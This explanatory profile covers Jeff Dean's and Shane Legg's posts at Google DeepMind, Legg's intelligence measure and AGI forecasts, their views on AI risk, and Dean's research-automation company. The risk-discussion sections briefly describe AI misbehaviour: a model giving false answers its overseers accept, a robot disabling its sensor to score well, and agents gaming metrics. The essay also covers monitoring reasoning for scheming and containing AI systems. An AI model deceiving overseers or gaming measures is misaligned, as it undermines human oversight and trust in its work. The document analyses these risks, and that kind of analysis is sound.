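# Jeff Dean and Shane Legg: their posts at Google DeepMind, AGI forecasts and views on AI risk

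## The posts Dean and Legg have held

Jeff Dean and Shane Legg are computer scientists who have both held senior scientific posts at Google DeepMind, the unit of Google that builds the Gemini AI models. Legg is one of the three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. He still works at Google DeepMind, where his title is Chief AGI Scientist, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Dean was Google's chief scientist from April 2023 until August 2026, when he left after 27 years at the company to found Discovery Loop, which he now runs.

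The "AGI" in Legg's title stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Definitions differ over how much of that range a system must cover. When Legg and two colleagues launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, their definition required all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg's own term "minimal AGI" refers to a system that only has to do roughly what a typical person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

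### Dean at Google, 1999 to 2023

Dean received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Washington in 1996. He then worked at a research laboratory of the computer maker DEC, where, according to the Wikipedia article *Jeff Dean*, he did much of his work with Sanjay Ghemawat, his closest collaborator for the next three decades. He joined Google in 1999. In a speech to graduates, quoted in GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*, Dean recalled that the company had 20 people and worked above a shop in Palo Alto. According to PYMNTS's *Google's Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company*, he was the company's 30th hire.

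Dean's reputation rests first on computing infrastructure. Between 2003 and 2006, Google engineers published papers on three systems that let the company store and process the web on large numbers of ordinary machines: the Google File System, MapReduce and the database BigTable. Ghemawat co-wrote all three papers, and Dean co-wrote the two on MapReduce and BigTable. With MapReduce, a programmer wrote one function to turn each record into labelled values and another to combine the values that shared a label. The system spread the work over thousands of computers and redid any work that a failed machine left unfinished. Engineers outside Google copied the design, and it became one of the foundations of what people later called big data.

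Dean turned to neural networks in 2011. That year he founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, with Andrew Ng, Greg Corrado and others, according to 新质动能's Chinese profile *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026). The group became famous in 2012 for a network that learned to pick out cats in YouTube videos without labelled examples. The result mattered mainly for its method, which was to train a neural network with far more computing power than most researchers had. Dean later promoted TensorFlow, a software library that Google and many outsiders used to build and train such networks, and the TPU, Google's own chip for running them.

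In April 2018 John Giannandrea stepped down as Google's head of search and AI, and Dean took over the AI half of the job. The Verge, in *Google veteran Jeff Dean takes over as company's AI chief*, interpreted the change as an attempt to push AI into more of Google's products. Dean became senior vice-president over Google Research, which included Google Brain at the time. Two leaders of the division's AI ethics team left in disputed circumstances in 2020 and 2021. At one time Dean led about 4,400 people, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *《置身谷内》！Jeff Dean上顶会自曝离职现场* (2026).

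### What the chief scientist's post was

In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged Google Brain with DeepMind. He and Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind with Legg, described the new roles in *Google DeepMind*, the public version of what they had told staff. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged unit and would lead the development of its most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and what remained of Google Research, and reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis. Press reports have since called him chief scientist of Google and of Google DeepMind, and both titles are correct.

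Pichai described Dean's new role as "elevated". The Brain team moved to a unit that Hassabis ran, and the rest of Google Research went to James Manyika, a Google executive who already ran the company's technology and society teams. After the merger, Dean had a higher title and reported directly to Pichai, but he managed neither of the two research organisations.

Dean was to help set the direction of AI research "alongside" Hassabis and to head Google's most critical technical work in AI, beginning with a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Google released these models as Gemini. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) cites Dean's LinkedIn profile, which gave his job as "Gemini overall co-technical lead". He shared that work with Oriol Vinyals, whom he had brought to Google in 2013, and with Noam Shazeer, a Gemini co-lead who had left for OpenAI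 by August 2026.

This makes Dean a builder of Gemini with a large say in how Google trained it, but it doesn't mean he decided when a model was safe enough to release. Pichai didn't specify in his note who made that decision. If authority followed the organisation chart, it lay with Hassabis and Pichai.

### The changes of 5 August 2026

The arrangement ended on Wednesday 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was handing over the running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair, remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, and took the newly created title of chief scientist of Alphabet, Cai reported for Reuters in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Dean had been chief scientist of Google, which Alphabet owns, and Pichai named nobody to succeed him in that post.

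Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took it over as senior vice-president. According to the memo, he oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. He reports to Pichai, and Hassabis advises him.

It is unclear how much changed in practice. Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab from day to day, according to the technology outlet The Information. Hassabis partly confirmed this in his memo, writing that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". The change of rank may matter more, since Hassabis ran the unit as a chief executive and Kavukcuoglu runs it as a senior vice-president. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that some DeepMind employees saw this as a further loss of influence for the once-independent lab.

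The same memo announced that Dean was leaving. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were not connected, and the known timing fits that reasonably well. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a new role for Hassabis, whereas Dean told Wired that the idea for his company had come together only in recent weeks. 新质动能 also relays an unsourced report that Pichai had tried several times to keep Dean and his colleagues. Still, all the named sources had reason to avoid suggesting turmoil. Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, rivals had hired away several of its best-known researchers, and Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on the day. No one has produced evidence against the spokesperson's account, and Google may simply have chosen to make two awkward announcements together.

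On the Wednesday morning, only about a dozen people inside Google knew Dean was leaving, according to 量子位's account of a talk he gave the following week. He told 139 close colleagues by video at half past eight, wrote to a wider group of staff at nine, and handed in his badge and laptop on Thursday 6 August.

### Discovery Loop

Dean founded Discovery Loop with Ghemawat, Vinyals and Quoc Le, another founder of Google Brain. Pichai's memo mentioned only Dean and Ghemawat. The company aims to automate the cycle of proposing, running and learning from experiments, and plans to start with machine learning research.

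The founders registered the company in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. Such a company seeks profit, but its charter also names a public benefit, and the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. The law doesn't say how much weight each should get, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the form protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the mission more than it compels them to do so. That seems to be roughly what Dean wanted. He told the New York Times, in an interview that Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes, that the founders might make decisions that did not serve the company's purely financial interests, and he presented this as an advantage over working inside a public company.

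Dean still has ties to Google, which is a founding investor in his company, Discovery Loop, and is supplying it with computing power for at least the first year. The two companies also plan to collaborate on a research framework for machine learning systems. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December 2026 that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet joined it, as did more than 200 individuals, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The company then had 43 people, about a hundredth of the number Dean had once led at Google. As chief executive, he has authority over what gets built that he lacked in his last post at Google, though he is subject to a board and to investors, including Google.

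### Legg at DeepMind

Legg came to the field from theory, writing his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter. The two also devised a mathematical definition of intelligence. Legg was expecting human-level AI by about 2028 long before most of his colleagues would discuss a date. In 2010 he left academia to found DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg later wrote in *From academia to industry* that they planned to combine machine learning with systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits in the brain work together, to build artificial agents with general intelligence. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk were among the early investors. Google bought the company in early 2014.

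Judging by their titles, DeepMind's three founders divided the work unevenly. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) answered a question about thinking machines for the website Edge in *General Purpose Learning Machines*. The piece lists Hassabis as a vice-president of engineering at Google DeepMind, Suleyman as its head of applied AI, and Legg as "AI Researcher".

Legg also served as chief scientist of DeepMind, the research company he had helped to found. Older profiles that give him this title can confuse readers, because from April 2023 Dean was chief scientist to the merged Google DeepMind. Dean's post had little in common with Legg's except the title, since it covered the whole of Google and had Gemini as its main task.

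Legg's title, Chief AGI Scientist, refers to a subject rather than a department. When Pichai divided up Google DeepMind's work in August 2026, he gave Gemini, frontier research and the product teams to Kavukcuoglu, and neither he nor Hassabis mentioned Legg in their memos. Legg may well have influence in private, as a founder who has spent 16 years at the lab and has known Hassabis throughout. But readers would be wrong to treat his public statements as coming from someone who can order a model delayed.

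### The DeepMind Institute

Legg's clearest formal authority comes from a more recent post, as managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched on 16 September 2026. He is also one of its directors, with Hassabis and Manyika. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported that the institute is meant to give researchers from inside and outside Google a place to argue about what AGI will do to society, and to put academic work into a form the public can follow.

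In the first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping the written reasoning of AI models open to inspection, so that people can check it for scheming and deception. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven policies for coping with economic disruption, Stephen Cave wrote on utopianism, and Hassabis contributed a proposal, already published on X, for testing the most advanced models. The directors warned that contributors would not always agree. The launch essay describes AGI as a system with the capabilities of a human brain, but within ten days one of the three directors had co-written a paper with a different view. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) proposed that AGI may instead arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

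The DeepMind Institute's essays do not bind Google. According to a disclaimer on the institute's website, they are meant to start conversations, and the writers speak for themselves, not for the company. Being a director of the institute also gives no authority over Gemini. Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, runs a large part of its research, and Hassabis can advise, but Kavukcuoglu, who oversees the models, is not a director.

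## Legg's theory of intelligence and his forecast of AGI by 2028

Before DeepMind, Legg worked mainly on how to measure intelligence in machines. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), builds on a definition he and Hutter published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted one scale that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots, whereas IQ only ranks people against other people. Legg still thinks the definition clarified what intelligence is, but for his forecast of AGI by 2028 he uses a simpler standard, the abilities of a typical person.

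### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarized their common features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To turn this into mathematics, they treated every task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or a whole world, sends back an observation and a reward. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can. A tester can therefore set any task by deciding what earns a reward, much as a trainer does with an animal. The agent's universal intelligence is:

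Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's score.

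There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

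Suppose that only three environments existed, and that two agents earned these rewards in them:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003 and agent B scores 0.125 + 0.100 + 0.028, so both total 0.253. B does far better in two of the three environments, but A's lead in the simplest one offsets this.

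Specialised systems score poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would get a very low score because it could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rated it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in the past, since that program can learn simple patterns almost anywhere. Because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, they also wondered whether a person would score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

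### Objections to the measure

The tie between A and B depends on the reference computer. On a different computer, the shortest program for environment 1 might take 3 bits and the shortest for environment 2 might take 2. Neither agent has changed, but A now scores 0.166 and B scores 0.291.

Legg and Hutter knew that Kolmogorov complexity varies with the reference computer. They were reassured by a theorem that switching computers changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expected that number to be small for any reasonable choice. But each one-bit change doubles or halves an environment's weight, so even a small change can alter how agents rank.

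In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference computer gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. They chose a computer on which a very short program describes a trap, an environment that behaves like an ordinary world while the agent follows a set policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The same method could push AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, close to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter described the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, as "entirely subjective".

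Leike and Hutter acknowledged that their reference computers are contrived. Their proof doesn't rule out that all sensible choices of computer would produce roughly the same ranking, but nobody has found a principled way to decide which choices are sensible. One could require that the computer be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

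Other critics object to favouring simple environments at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defended that appeal by arguing that a test should, on average, reward agents for preferring simple explanations. That seems reasonable, but a rule for choosing between explanations is not obviously a good rule for deciding which tasks matter.

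The score also cannot be calculated in practice. To find the shortest program for an environment, one would have to know which shorter candidates never finish running, and no general method can determine that. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests avoiding this problem by considering how long a program runs as well as its length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a working test by running agents on a sample of randomly generated programs and averaging the rewards. This gives a usable number, but it still depends on the programming language that generates the sample.

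In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg conceded that the reference computer in his theory of intelligence was a free parameter and an unresolved part of the problem. He proposed choosing one that favours the kinds of environments people live in or, more simply, taking human intelligence as the standard. He reasoned that people already know what human intelligence is and that it is powerful, and that a machine that matched it would transform the economy.

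The theory may have been more useful as a guide to building AI. Legg's thesis proposed testing a machine by having it fill in missing words in a text, and Patel pointed out that developers now train language models in much the same way. Legg replied that AIXI is an ideal sequence predictor plus search and a reward signal. On that view, a very good predictor already has most of what a general agent needs.

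### Minimal AGI

Legg helped popularise the term AGI without defining it. In the early 2000s he suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a name for work on machines that could do many different things. Legg meant it as the name of a field of study, but people online soon began using it for a kind of machine and asking when it would arrive. That use needed a definition, and Legg has said that not supplying one was perhaps a mistake.

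Legg gives his current definition of AGI in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast from December 2025. He sets the bar for minimal AGI at what people can typically do, because a lower bar would include machines that fail at things we expect of almost anyone, and many people would fail a much higher one. Full AGI would be able to do everything human minds can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence would go beyond that, but Legg acknowledges that every definition of it he has tried has had serious problems.

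Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. But the abilities may not arrive in that order. An AI could produce original mathematics, an ability that belongs to full AGI, and still fall short of minimal AGI because it can't do some ordinary task.

In the podcast, Legg said that AI still did some ordinary things badly. It could speak roughly 150 languages but was poor at learning a new job over time. It could recognise the cars in a picture but might misjudge which was bigger, because it didn't allow for distance. It also had trouble counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of this, though he thought some fixes would need new designs as well as more data. Learning over time, for instance, might need a separate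 memory for recent events, whose contents developers would gradually train into the main model. He had also named the lack of such a memory as a weakness in 2023.

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The AI would first attempt a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which typical human performance was already known. Failing any one of them would rule it out. If it passed them all, a team allowed to examine its inner workings would spend a few months looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. If the team found none, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes.

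The test is demanding, and the hostile team's search makes it hard for a developer to pass by training on the questions. But the result depends on what the testers count as typical and cognitive, and someone would also have to decide how long the team should search before giving up.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In 2009 Legg predicted that when human-level AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. In September 2026 he himself rejected claims that it had arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, citing Astra as evidence.

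Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), he judged the new models by OpenAI's own definition of AGI, AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He granted that they could do some impressive things but thought they did not yet meet it.

That doesn't quite settle whether Astra is minimal AGI. An AI might do most paid office work and still misread a simple diagram, or match a typical person at everything while lacking the expertise of a lawyer or an engineer. 凤凰网's account doesn't include an example of a task that Astra failed. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay, which Legg co-signed that week, comes closer to supporting his position by his own test. As Constantin reported, the essay said that current systems still failed at some basic tasks and that the directors expected those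 gaps to close soon. Under Legg's test, one such failure is enough to rule out minimal AGI, so his position is consistent. All three men also have a commercial interest in the answer, since Brockman's company sells Astra, Huang's sells AI chips and Legg works for a competitor.

### The forecast since 2009

Legg traces his forecast to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and came to believe that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms that could exploit them would become increasingly valuable, so researchers would probably find some. During the 2020s, it should then become possible to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, which he expected to lead eventually to AGI. He told Patel in 2023 that training on that scale had begun.

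Legg first set out the forecast systematically in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He thought finding the right algorithms, especially for what the brain's cortex does, would replace computing power as the main obstacle. In the comments, Carl Shulman questioned how Legg could be 90% confident of a range of only 18 years when other capable people disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the ones he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he acknowledged that they were probably a biased sample.

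Two of Legg's shorter-range forecasts were right about the direction of progress but about two years too early. In 2009 he expected a supercomputer to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. Frontier was the first to do so on the standard benchmark, in 2022. At the end of 2011 he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The nearest match was probably DeepMind's Gato, which also appeared in 2022 but did not handle sound.

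His main forecast, for AGI itself, is still open.

| Date and source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009, blog post | "roughly human level AGI" | Most likely about 2025, expected value 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, written interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011, blog post quoted by Patel | "human level AGI" | "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" |
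| October 2023, interview with Patel | AGI, able to do what people typically can | "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028" |
| December 2025, Google DeepMind podcast | Minimal AGI | "probably about two or so" years away, 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026, Financial Times, reported by 凤凰网 | Minimal AGI | Still 50% by 2028 |

Legg's stated forecast has hardly changed in 17 years. But each year without AGI should lower the odds of meeting a fixed deadline, unless the forecaster has learned something that raises them. We can use Legg's log-normal distribution from 2011 to check how much his view has changed.

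A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates. Measured from the beginning of 2012, the most likely wait was 13 years and the average wait was 16. Those two numbers determine the curve. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, then e^(m − s²) = 13 and e^(m + s²/2) = 16. This makes s about 0.37 and the median wait, e^m, about 14.9 years, so Legg gave AGI even odds of arriving by a date close to the start of 2027.

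In October 2023, with no AGI yet, this curve gave a 51% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, almost exactly what Legg told Patel. By September 2026 the curve gave only about 30%, but Legg was still saying 50%, so he had in effect become more optimistic.

The calculation assumes that AGI had not arrived by September 2026, that Legg was forecasting the same event throughout, and that he had learned nothing since 2011 except that it hadn't happened yet. Starting the curve in 2010 instead lowers the result from 30% to about 28%. The curve is only a rough guide to what he believed. In the written interview of 2011, he put the chance of AGI by 2018 at 10%, but the curve gives only 1% or 2%.

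The exact deadline makes more difference. When Legg said "by 2028" in 2023, he joked that people would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, which suggests he meant the end of 2028. If he meant the start, the curve's figure for September 2026 drops to about 17%, which would make his 50% look even more optimistic.

A change in what Legg was forecasting could matter more than either. He didn't define "human level" in his 2009 forecast, and in the 2011 interview he called it a rather vague term. If he meant roughly what he now calls minimal AGI, his forecast has become more optimistic. If he meant something closer to full AGI, it has moved later, because his December 2025 estimates put full AGI between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. The first reading seems more likely, though the old posts aren't specific enough to confirm it. Legg gave Patel the same date under the newer definition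 and didn't suggest that he was now forecasting something easier.

There is also no agreed test for whether the forecast has come true. Legg has proposed one, but OpenAI and Nvidia have already shown that they don't intend to wait for his judgment. His test would also be slow. If a company released a plausible candidate for AGI in December 2028, the team looking for its failures would still be working when the deadline passed.

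## What each man has said and signed about AI risk

Legg has warned since at least 2011 that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Dean has talked more about how developers can steer AI towards useful ends. He now runs a company that is trying to automate AI research, which could make AI progress much faster and harder to control.

### Legg's answers in 2011

Legg gave his 2011 forecast in a written interview that was mostly about the dangers of AI. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about that subject.

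Asked how likely it was that badly done AI would lead to human extinction, Legg replied that it depended on the period. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would play some part. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. That range applies only if the AI is badly done, so it is not his overall probability that AI will kill everyone.

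Legg doubted that researchers could prove an AI safe before they knew how it would work. He thought some theoretical problems were worth studying in advance, but that abstract analysis of a machine nobody understood would be very shaky. He wanted much more money spent on reducing the risk, though he saw culture as the bigger obstacle, since few researchers took the idea of human-level AI in their lifetimes seriously. He also worried that when they did, large companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

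### The extinction statement and ethical reasoning

In May 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Legg's signature shows that he thought the danger deserved attention, but the statement includes no estimate of its probability and no policy proposals.

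In his October 2023 interview with Patel, Legg said that trying to contain or limit a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy, and that developers would have to make it ethical from the start. He based his proposal on how a careful person handles a hard decision. The AI would list its possible actions, predict the outcome of each, judge those outcomes by ethical principles and take the best action, while people kept checking its reasoning.

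Legg contrasted this with the usual way of making a chatbot behave, in which developers reward good answers and so change what the model tends to say first. He compared that to training oneself out of a bad habit. The training helps, but it corrects the model at a limited number of points, and the model may still behave badly in situations the training didn't cover.

Patel objected that an AI could understand human ethics and still not care about it. A model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics, he said, so something has to make it follow the intended principles and not others it knows. Legg answered that developers should specify the principles and check that the system follows them at least as well as a group of human experts would. He said society, not engineers, should choose the principles. He accepted that rewarding a system for appearing ethical had dangers, and thought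 inspecting its reasoning would be more robust.

That doesn't fully answer Patel. Inspection can reveal bad values only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's choices. Legg also argued that an AI that consistently acted on good values would avoid undermining them. But an AI with slightly wrong values would have the same reason to protect its own. Legg's proposal is more convincing as a way to get good decisions from a system that already has roughly the right aims than as a way to give it those aims.

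In 2024 OpenAI described a similar method called deliberative alignment, which trains models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. It made models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, a much easier task than keeping a superintelligence ethical.

### The 2025 safety plan

Legg co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's long research plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, with 29 others. Rohin Shah is the lead author, and Legg is listed near the end, among the senior researchers. His authorship therefore shows that he was willing to endorse the plan, but not that he devised any particular part of it.

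Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four classes by asking who or what is at fault:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses AI to do harm | A criminal gets help attacking a power grid |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend | The AI gives answers it knows are false but that its overseers will accept |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | An AI running a grid overloads a line that needed repairs |
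| Structural risks | Many people and AIs interact badly, with no single one at fault | Competing companies each cut back on safety to keep up |

The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues would counter misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, restricting who can use those abilities and protecting the models from theft. To counter misalignment, developers would first try to train a model with the right aims, using other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't check alone. In case that failed, they would also limit and monitor what the model could do.

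If containment is temporary, the second defence can be reconciled with Legg's remark to Patel that containment would probably fail. Legg was talking about systems that would ultimately be very capable, whereas the 2025 plan covers AI up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. Restrictions might contain such a system long enough to find out whether its training had worked.

### Legg on pace, September 2026

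In 2023, Patel asked Legg whether labs should set safety requirements for each level of capability and pause if they couldn't meet them. Legg called this sensible but hard to turn into concrete rules. Legg took a similar position in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 12 September 2026).

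Legg told the Financial Times that AI was advancing very fast and that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. According to 凤凰网, he was responding to a version of Amodei's proposal that would slow the release of the most advanced models without stopping research altogether. He thought the idea was worth considering but that how to carry it out needed serious discussion, which does not commit Google DeepMind to slowing down.

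Delaying releases would give outsiders more time to prepare for misuse. It would do less to reduce dangers inside a lab, where a company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

In an essay for the DeepMind Institute published that week, Shah and Dragan criticised GPT-6 Astra for what they saw as a worrying decline in how openly it showed its reasoning. They warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable, and thought regulation could help. Legg may not share their view on regulation. If they are right about the trend, it is a serious problem for his 2023 proposal, which depends on people being able to read how an AI reached its decisions.

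### Dean on steering AI

In 2016, while Dean ran Google Brain, researchers there, including Amodei, joined colleagues elsewhere to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This influential early paper described practical ways in which a learning system could do unintended harm. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision instead of cleaning. Dean was not an author, so the paper is weak evidence of his own views.

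Dean co-wrote *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) with the computer scientists David Patterson and John Hennessy, among others. They worried that AI researchers were splitting into one camp that wanted to leave the technology alone and another that wanted too much regulation. They instead wanted people who build AI to work deliberately for the common good, and set 18 milestones for research in fields such as education, health care and science. They wrote as though AI's effects were not yet settled, and thought that both policymakers and engineers could improve them.

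Dean addressed loss of control more directly on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025, where he appeared with Noam Shazeer. He placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He wanted to use policy and technical safeguards to avoid a future in which computers take over, and he regarded doing so as an engineering problem. He compared it to making aircraft software, which can kill people when it fails but which engineers have learned to make very reliable.

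Patel pointed out that an aircraft doesn't design its own successor. Shazeer replied that checking text seems easier than writing it, so language models should be able to spot dangerous output from other language models. That may work when the checker can recognise the danger, but it is less reassuring if the checker shares the other model's faults or is much less capable.

Dean's comparison also depends on knowledge that AI developers don't yet have. Aircraft engineers can specify what a flight control program must do and test whether it does it. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that current AI safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Dean may still be right that safety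 is an engineering problem, but engineers are a long way from solving it.

### Discovery Loop's research plan

In the same podcast, Dean said that better hardware and better algorithms could reinforce each other. His company, Discovery Loop, is trying to build a similar cycle into research. Its website lists four steps: propose an experiment, implement and run it, examine the results, and use them to refine the next attempt. The founders want AI to carry out the whole cycle, with thousands of experiments running at once.

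Suppose the company wants a model that learns more from the same amount of data. An AI agent might propose a change to the training method, write the code and train two small models, one with the change and one without. If the changed model predicted new text better, the agent would keep the change and test it on a larger model. Otherwise it would record the failure and try something else. Other agents would be testing different changes at the same time.

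The founders plan to apply this to their own machine learning systems first, because that gives rapid feedback, Dean wrote in a launch thread he and Jacobs published on the website of the investor Radical Ventures. The company would later turn to other fields. 第一财经 (Yicai), a Chinese business news outlet, lists chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials, and *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds cheaper solar energy.

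Because the plan starts with machine learning, it is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. If the agents find a better way to train models, the company can use it to train better agents. Journalists also use the term more loosely. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applies it to models that keep learning after their developers have finished training them, which need not involve any AI research.

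Discovery Loop co-founder Quoc Le acknowledged that today's models are not very good at coming up with ideas that are both new and worth trying, Yicai reported, so people and AI will propose experiments together at first. The long-term aim is to automate more of the process.

When Dean announced the company's funding, he wrote that by December 2026 it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models, infrastructure and other problems. He also estimated that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people he had seen elsewhere. Neither figure shows how quickly the company's AI is improving. Dean didn't say how many loops had produced lasting improvements or how large the gains were, and he didn't name the measures behind his productivity estimate.

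Whether a process like this keeps speeding up depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find. If the first round takes 10 days and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, 50 rounds take about 100 days. If each round instead takes 10% longer, because the easy improvements have gone, 50 rounds take about 32 years. Real research wouldn't follow either pattern exactly, and the supply of computing power would limit the faster one. In 2011, Legg wrote that self-improvement could be very fast or could run into steeply diminishing returns. He also expected people to begin the work of making a human-level AI superhuman, with the AI improving itself only later.

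### What could go wrong with automated research

In a 2025 safety plan, Legg, Shah and their colleagues wrote that AI progress could plausibly accelerate quickly. They warned that automated research could produce more and better AI systems, which would then automate still more research. People would have very little time to notice a problem and respond before the next, more capable system arrived.

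Discovery Loop's founders believe they can automate any learning loop "with measurable outcomes". It is easy to measure how well a model predicts text, but hard to measure whether it is honest when nobody is checking. A company could therefore automate work on making AI more capable long before it could automate work on making it safe. Agents might also find ways to raise a score without making the improvement it was supposed to measure.

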